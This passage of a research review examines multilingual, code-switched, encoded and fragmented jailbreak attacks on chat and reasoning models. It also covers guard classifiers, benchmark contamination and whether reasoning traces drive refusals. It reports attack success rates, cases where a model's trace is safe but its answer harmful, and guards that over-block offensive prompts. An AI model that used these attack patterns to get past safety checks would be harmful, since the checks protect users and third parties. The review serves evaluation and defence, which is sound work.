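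BanglaShield labelled at most 1.0% of the unsafe prompts in any form as safe, far fewer than the chat models did. But the test favours the classifier, because 576 of its 698 safe prompts are customer complaints that the team generated from product reviews with fixed templates. A complaint about packaging is much easier to distinguish from a request for a weapon than a harmless question about weapons is. The test prompts also come from the same collections as the training prompts. On a harder subset based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, BanglaShield still classified 84.3% of the prompts in Bangla script correctly, while the chat models averaged 9.0%.

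### Published prompts and the case of Claude 3

In the 2024 test by Yoo and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers about an eighth as often as GPT-4o. The test was based on MultiJail requests, most of which came from a collection Anthropic had published. Anthropic could have used that collection in safety training, so Claude may have refused the code-switched prompts because it had learned to refuse the English originals.

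Some results fit this suspicion. Claude's rate was about four times as high when the same requests were entirely in Korean, possibly because the English words in the mixed prompts were enough for it to recognise a request it had seen. But stronger English safety training would produce the same pattern without any memory of particular prompts.

Newly written prompts are a better test than published ones. Van Doren and Ford had specialists write new requests, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 still gave harmful answers only about half as often as GPT-4o, so Claude's advantage didn't depend entirely on published prompts. That advantage was much smaller than in 2024, though the Claude version, prompts and judges were different. Familiarity with MultiJail may explain part of Claude 3's low rate of harmful answers, but probably not all of it.

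*Lost in Refusal* illustrates how training on a small number of test examples can affect a result. It added 47 refusal examples to a fine-tuning set, all taken from MultiJail, which it also used for testing. In one experiment, including five copies of each example lowered the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 5.6 percentage points compared with fine-tuning without them, but also increased refusals of harmless requests. The paper warns that part of the apparent benefit could come from the guard classifier that judged the answers, which may respond more to explicit refusal phrases than to the absence of harm.

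Filters can rely on known prompts even more directly. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested one that stores 13,811 unsafe English prompts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together in any language. The filter compares a new prompt with every stored one:

block the prompt if its highest similarity to any stored prompt ≥ a chosen threshold

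The team translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and measured the effect on a Qwen model, a Llama model and GPT-3.5. The filter cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2% on prompts from the same collection as the stored ones. The reduction was 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on the most varied test set.

The 96.2% reduction probably required a threshold that allowed more false alarms and would block many ordinary users. When the team limited false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of unsafe prompts from its own source collection.

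The GPT line's results don't fit fixes this narrow, because GPT-5.2 improved on TukaBench's newly written requests. OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5.2 against broad types of attack, which would also help with new prompts.

### Guard classifiers

A service can become safer without any change to the model inside it. If a guard classifier blocks a prompt that the model would have answered, a tester who sees only the service will record a refusal:

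success rate of the service = success rate of the model × share of successful prompts that the guard lets through

Kabir and colleagues estimated the effect by combining six chat models' answers with several guards' decisions on the same prompts. The table gives the average share of harmful and severe requests that the models at least partly complied with.

| Filter | Bangla script (%) | Mixed (%) | Latin letters (%) |
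|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| The chat model's own classification | 30.2 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 19.3 |
| PolyGuard | 19.6 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| IndicGuard | 16.5 | 16.6 | 22.6 |

On mixed prompts, the IndicGuard filter cut compliance by 55%, from 36.6% to 16.6%. That is nearly as large as the relative fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 in TukaBench, so a filter added between two tests could be mistaken for an improvement between model generations. But PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked up to 63% of prompts that were merely offensive, which a model should have answered usefully.

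Guards and models also tend to miss the same requests. IndicGuard let through about a third of all unsafe mixed prompts, but 45% of the harmful and severe ones that the models complied with (16.6 ÷ 36.6). This overlap most affects self-screening, in which a chat model checks its own prompts, and which reduced compliance by only about five points. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 23.3% of mixed requests without any filter, less than any other model did with self-screening.

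Mixing languages weakens many guards too. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced the classifier of that name, tested several guards on Yoo and colleagues' prompts. All except Llama Guard 3 performed considerably worse on the mixed versions than on the English originals. The PolyGuard classifier did best overall, but a guard that covers many languages separately can still lose accuracy when a prompt combines them.

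Two of Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test with prompts on those subjects could find Fable much safer than Mythos, even though their safety training is the same. Those safeguards should make little difference for prompts about fraud or hate speech. The model also handled harmful requests better with the instructions Anthropic gives it in its chat application, so results from the application and from the model without those instructions are not interchangeable.

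### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both targeted fixes and checks on whether they generalise. OpenAI trains the model against automated attackers and retests it on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Half of the prompts in its fixed attack set come from an attacker not used in training. OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so the results reflect the model alone.

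GPT-6 Astra refused more of the attacks than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI's attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models should therefore be expected to score lower. TukaBench's screening against GPT-5.2 had the opposite effect. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so greater caution is less likely to explain its progress than it is to explain GPT-5.2's. The card describes the jailbreak tests by type of risk and attacker, not by language.

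*Section 8*, an independent summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Translation attacks have been most effective in other languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page also covers Swahili and Yoruba, with Yoruba scores ranging from 87.0% to 98.5%, but these scores measure general ability, which does not guarantee safety in a language.

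Anthropic's tests also show that newer models are not always safer. Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

None of these descriptions mentions code-switched or transliterated prompts, and Google, Meta and Alibaba do not appear to have published results on them either. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic text, but does not say how much of its safety data is in each language. The OpenAI and Anthropic accounts also leave unclear whether safety training included mixed-language requests or excluded public test sets such as MultiJail.

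## Whether reasoning models reconsider a request once they have understood it

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. If it translates a mixed-language request into plain English in its trace, it may refuse what it would otherwise have answered. In experiments by Al Ghanim and colleagues and by Bin Safi, models usually refused more often when told to decode a transliterated prompt before answering. A reasoning model might decode such a prompt without being told to.

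For this to explain a decline in code-switching jailbreaks, three things have to happen:

1. The model restates the request in its trace, usually in English, without losing the meaning. Checking this requires traces from mixed-language prompts and someone who can judge the translation.
2. The restatement resembles requests that the model learned to refuse, so the trace identifies the harm. Checking this requires labels for the traces as well as the answers, and harmless requests for comparison.
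3. The answer follows the trace. Checking this requires an experiment that changes the trace and measures what happens to the answer.

No published study appears to have done all of this with harmful code-switched prompts. Most of the evidence comes from prompts written entirely in one language.

### Restating the request in English

Reasoning models tend to work in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a family of Qwen 2.5 models trained to reason on 1,000 English examples. Given maths problems in other languages, the models reasoned mainly in English but quoted phrases from the problem and worked out what each one meant. In a Japanese question about rolls of fibre, for instance, s1 quoted the word for "that" and concluded in English that it referred to the blue fibre. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 81.0% of the problems across eleven languages,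 compared with 70.9% for the Qwen model it was built on.

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that two larger models, QwQ (32B) and Qwen 3 (30B), reasoned in a different language from the one they answered in more than 90% of the time. The models tested sometimes reasoned in the language of the prompt or in Chinese when the prompt was in Japanese or Korean, but consistently reasoned in English when it was in Swahili or Telugu.

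However, the restatement can be wrong. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models generally reason better in English, but they sometimes make translation errors that they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the language of the question. One mistranslated word could make the restatement of a harmful request look harmless. The risk is greatest in languages the model knows poorly. When Tam and colleagues made four models reason in English, the models solved an average of 87.7% of a set of maths problems in Chinese but only 57.4% of the same problems in Swahili. A prompt that mixes Swahili with English should be easier to restate, since part of it needs no translation.

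### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method intended to make models consider their safety rules before they answer. OpenAI used it for o1, its first line of reasoning models. The company first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then places the relevant rules in the model's instructions and collects answers whose reasoning refers to them. Next, it deletes the rules from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a judge model that is given the rules rewards good answers.

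The announcement includes a trace that closely matches the restate-then-refuse explanation. A user encodes a request for help hiding a payment from the police by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decodes the request, identifies the cipher as an attempt to get round the rules, considers the policy on illegal behaviour and refuses. This is only one example, chosen by OpenAI, so it may not be typical.

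OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports strong generalisation to situations outside the training data, but the announcement gives no figures for a model trained only on plain English requests and then tested on other languages and encodings, which would bear directly on code-switching. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi expects that working out what a user wants and then checking it against policy will stop most jailbreaks, but points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models that did not reason this way. The translated and mixed-language prompts of 2023 and early 2024 were also designed against such models.

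Later work gives some support to the idea behind the method. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that ordinary refusal training leaves models dependent on superficial cues, which unfamiliar jailbreaks lack. Safety improved considerably when the researchers sampled several answers and selected the best, so the models seemed to have knowledge that they did not reliably use. However, selecting the best of several answers makes a model look safer than it is when it answers once. A model that refuses only 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of refusing at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

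It is less clear whether English examples of safety reasoning are enough for other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project that fine-tuned a reasoning model on safety examples. Translating the reasoning in those examples gave the best multilingual results and often made the model safer in English too. The project relied on an automatic judge that had not been calibrated against human labels, so this is only weak evidence that English-only reasoning data carries over imperfectly.

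Training a model on a reasoning model's refusals without its reasoning can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts, and reports that this compromised safety. Perhaps refusals generalise poorly without the reasoning that led to them, but establishing that would require a comparison with models trained on the reasoning as well.

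### When a model decides to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to choose whether to refuse or answer by the time it writes its first words. A reasoning model could choose before its reasoning trace begins, during it or at the end. If it chooses before, restating the request in the trace cannot change that choice.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They generated five reasoning traces for each request and five answers from each trace, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They compared how much the scores varied across all answers to a request with how much they varied among answers from the same trace. If every answer from one trace scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall but zero within each trace,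 so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation.

Fixing the trace made the outcome much more predictable on all four models. On GPT-OSS (20B), which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the standard deviation within a trace averaged only 0.003. The model refused many requests whatever the trace contained, and may have decided on those beforehand.

To find when the model decides whether to comply, the team took 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut the traces off after each sentence and let the model continue from there. On a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about fraud, the average compliance score was 0.00 when the trace began with the model noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, and 0.98 when it began with the model trying to figure out how someone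 might commit it. Both openings restated the same crime in plain English. A model that restates a request clearly may therefore still comply if it treats the request as its own problem to solve.

On GPT-OSS the outcome developed more gradually over the trace, which looks more like reconsidering. The two models also differ in size, design and developer, so deliberative alignment may not explain the difference. All the requests came from English test sets, so Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether a trace that begins by translating would follow either pattern.

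They also tried removing a refusal direction from the models' activations, as Wang and colleagues had done with ordinary chat models. In the reasoning models, this increased compliance less reliably and lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems more entangled with general reasoning in these models.

### Safe reasoning, harmful answer

The most direct evidence from other languages comes from *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 3 (8B) and Gemma 4 (12B) on MultiJail prompts in English and six other languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Qwen gave harmful answers to 11.75% of the English prompts and Gemma to 4.76%. The rates were higher in most of the other languages, even though reasoning models often write their traces in English whatever the language of the prompt.

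One possible reason is that prompts in other languages lead to worse reasoning. To check, the team took the trace a model had written for the English version of each prompt and inserted it before the model answered the translation. They also counted the cases in which a judge labelled the original trace safe but the answer harmful.

| Language | Qwen 3: harmful, own trace (%) | Qwen 3: harmful, trace from English (%) | Qwen 3: safe trace but harmful answer (%) | Gemma 4: harmful, own trace (%) | Gemma 4: harmful, trace from English (%) | Gemma 4: safe trace but harmful answer (%) |
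|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21 | 10.48 | 2.54 | 6.67 | 6.03 | 3.17 |
| Korean | 14.92 | 15.24 | 3.81 | 8.25 | 8.57 | 5.40 |
| Thai | 13.33 | 11.43 | 2.86 | 6.98 | 6.98 | 4.44 |
| Afrikaans | 15.56 | 14.92 | 4.76 | 9.84 | 8.89 | 6.03 |
| Nepali | 27.62 | 27.94 | 6.67 | 7.62 | 6.67 | 3.81 |
| Bengali | 15.87 | 16.19 | 5.71 | 11.11 | 10.79 | 6.67 |
| Average | 16.09 | 16.03 | 4.39 | 8.41 | 7.99 | 4.92 |

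Swapping the traces barely changed the rates on average. If the answer depended only on the trace, the rates should have moved to the English levels of 11.75% and 4.76%, so at least part of the gap must arise after the reasoning, when the model writes its answer in the other language.

This seems to contradict the finding that the trace nearly determines the outcome, and Qwen 3 (8B) was in both studies. But Yamaguchi and colleagues followed individual requests, while Zhang and colleagues report averages. An average stays the same if swapping the traces makes ten answers safe and ten others harmful. The swapped traces may also have been too similar to the originals to change much.

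Assuming that the judge assessed the same answers in both counts, about 27% of Qwen's harmful answers in the six languages followed a safe reasoning trace (4.39 ÷ 16.09), compared with 59% of Gemma's (4.92 ÷ 8.41). When Qwen gave a harmful answer, its reasoning had therefore usually failed to reject the request, while Gemma more often reasoned safely and then answered anyway. These shares are probably upper limits on how often a model recognised harm and ignored it, because a trace can count as safe without identifying any danger.

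Zhang and colleagues suspect that models draw less on their reasoning when they answer in languages other than English. They measured how much the trace contributed, compared with all the preceding text, as the model produced each word of its answer:

think gap score = contribution of the trace in English − contribution of the trace in the other language

The gap was widest in Nepali for Qwen and in Bengali for Gemma, which were also the languages with the most harmful answers. With six languages per model, this at most suggests a link between the gap and harmful answers.

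To test for cause and effect, the team first ran a separate set of jailbreak prompts with reasoning on and off to find small units of the network that mattered much more when it was on. Disabling those units raised the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 15.46% to 31.07% for Qwen and from 7.89% to 51.79% for Gemma. Disabling the same number of random units raised it only to 15.87% and 9.43%. The chosen units clearly matter for safety, but they may also support refusals that don't depend on the reasoning trace. Repeating the experiment with reasoning off would show whether they do. The team did not use the on-and-off runs to compare success rates.

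They then trained the units by rewarding the models whenever the trace and the answer took the same stance, safe or not. Qwen's average rate fell to 1.63% and Gemma's to 1.72%. Qwen's rate fell by nearly fourteen percentage points, but repairing every mismatch would have lowered it by only about four, so the training must also have changed the reasoning itself or made the model more cautious. General caution does not seem to explain the extra drop, since Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.4% to 6.4%. When the team trained random units instead, harmful answers fell almost as far, but Qwen refused 52% of harmless requests.

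### Forcing the language of the reasoning

If English restatements trigger refusals, making a model reason in English should produce fewer harmful answers than making it reason in the language of the request. Tam and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening words of the reasoning trace, such as "Okay" for English. They gave four models translations of 2,000 user prompts that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged.

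| Language of the prompt | Harmful answers, reasoning in English (%) | Harmful answers, reasoning in the prompt's language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Spanish | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Russian | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Japanese | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Korean | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Swahili | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Telugu | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The averages are 7.2% and 7.9%, and Russian accounts for nearly all of the difference. On the two largest models, QwQ and Qwen 3, English reasoning increased harmful answers by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in Chinese, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. The averages don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning outside English and Chinese reduces toxicity, but the results don't favour English either. The low rates in Swahili and Telugu probably reflect poor comprehension, since the models also did worst in those two languages on the maths test.

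It later became apparent that supplying the first words of the trace could change the outcome for reasons unrelated to language. One of the four models was the same DeepSeek-trained Llama whose refusals often depended on the first sentence of its trace.

### Harm that a model has to infer

A model can also recover a hidden meaning in English and still fail to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. It compared requests stated outright with the same requests split into incomplete fragments, followed by a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The table gives the share of safe outcomes for some of the models when the prompt contained no other text.

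| Model | Stated outright (%) | Two fragments (%) | Three linked fragments (%) | Four fragments with a missing link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 27 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 77 | 72 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87 | 76 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 100 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 84 | 74 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 48 | 30 | 28 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
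| Average of all 15 | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |

An outcome counted as unsafe only if the answer fully served the harmful aim. Partial help therefore counted as safe, and actual refusals may have been rarer than safe outcomes. When the team placed the fragments within 64,000 tokens of other text, the average rates of safe outcomes fell to between 40% and 45%, while requests stated outright still had a safe outcome 95% of the time.

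The models accurately reconstructed similar harmless requests, so poor comprehension was not the main obstacle to refusal. Giving models more room to reason made them refuse more often and recognise the harm more often in their traces, but it did not eliminate unsafe answers. Gemini 3 Pro, also a reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to most of the reconstructed requests.

The fragment test resembles code-switching only in part. In both, the model receives the harmful meaning in an unfamiliar form, and safety depends on whether it checks that meaning once it has recovered it. But a code-switched prompt still asks for the harmful thing directly, whereas in the fragment test the model has to work out the aim before it can object. This fits the results, in which GPT-4.1 went from no unsafe answers to at least 73% on the fragment test, while mixing languages hardly changed GPT-4o's rate in the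 test by Akinode and colleagues. These models evidently treated a mixed-language request much more like a stated request than an inferred one. The fragment test shows that a model can understand a harmful request and still not refuse it, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often that happens with mixed languages.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found the same problem with translated requests. Each harmful request came with a link to a web page that would help with it, and the model could choose to open the page. When four commercial models opened the page, they gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, which commercial models understand well. For four small open models, the rate fell from 64.3% to 52.7% in languages with less text, largely because the models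 failed to produce usable answers. The harmful page makes this a harder test than a plain request, and the study was not designed to measure the effect of reasoning.

### Separating reasoning from everything else that changed

Reasoning models are usually newer than the models they replace, and often differ in size, training data and safety training. Comparing GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, with GPT-5.2 therefore cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, especially as the variant of GPT-5.2 in TukaBench is unknown. Reasoning models also differed from one another on TukaBench's mixed prompts. GPT-OSS did about as well as GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the smaller GPT-OSS refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests, so some of that family's safety probably comes from caution rather than from understanding what the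 user wants.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found no firm basis for concluding that reasoning makes models safer. In some tests, reasoning exposed a disguised harmful aim and the model refused, but in others reasoning models remained vulnerable, including to multilingual prompts. The survey cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, in which attacks succeeded more often in English than in Chinese on both models, so reasoning had not removed the difference between languages.

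The trace is also uncertain evidence. Tam and colleagues cite research showing that reasoning models can omit from their traces a hint or shortcut that influenced the answer. When a model translates a request in its trace, calls it harmful and refuses, it may therefore have already decided to refuse because of a single English word in the prompt. Reading more traces cannot settle whether this happened, but experiments that replace or cut off the trace can. The experiments so far suggest that the trace strongly influences the answer in English and has a weaker influence in some other languages.

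Models such as Qwen 3 allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The same harmful requests would have to appear in English and in mixed form under both settings. Restating a request should help mixed prompts more than English ones, which need no translation, so the quantity of interest is:

extra benefit for mixed prompts = (mixed rate − English rate with reasoning off) − (mixed rate − English rate with reasoning on)

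Suppose that turning reasoning on lowers the success rate from 30% to 12% on mixed-language prompts and from 10% to 8% on English ones. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, so reasoning reduces the success rate by 16 points more on mixed prompts, as the restate-then-refuse explanation predicts. If both rates fell by 5 points instead, reasoning would have made the model safer in general, but no more so on mixed prompts than on English ones. The researcher would also have to count deflections with reasoning on and off.
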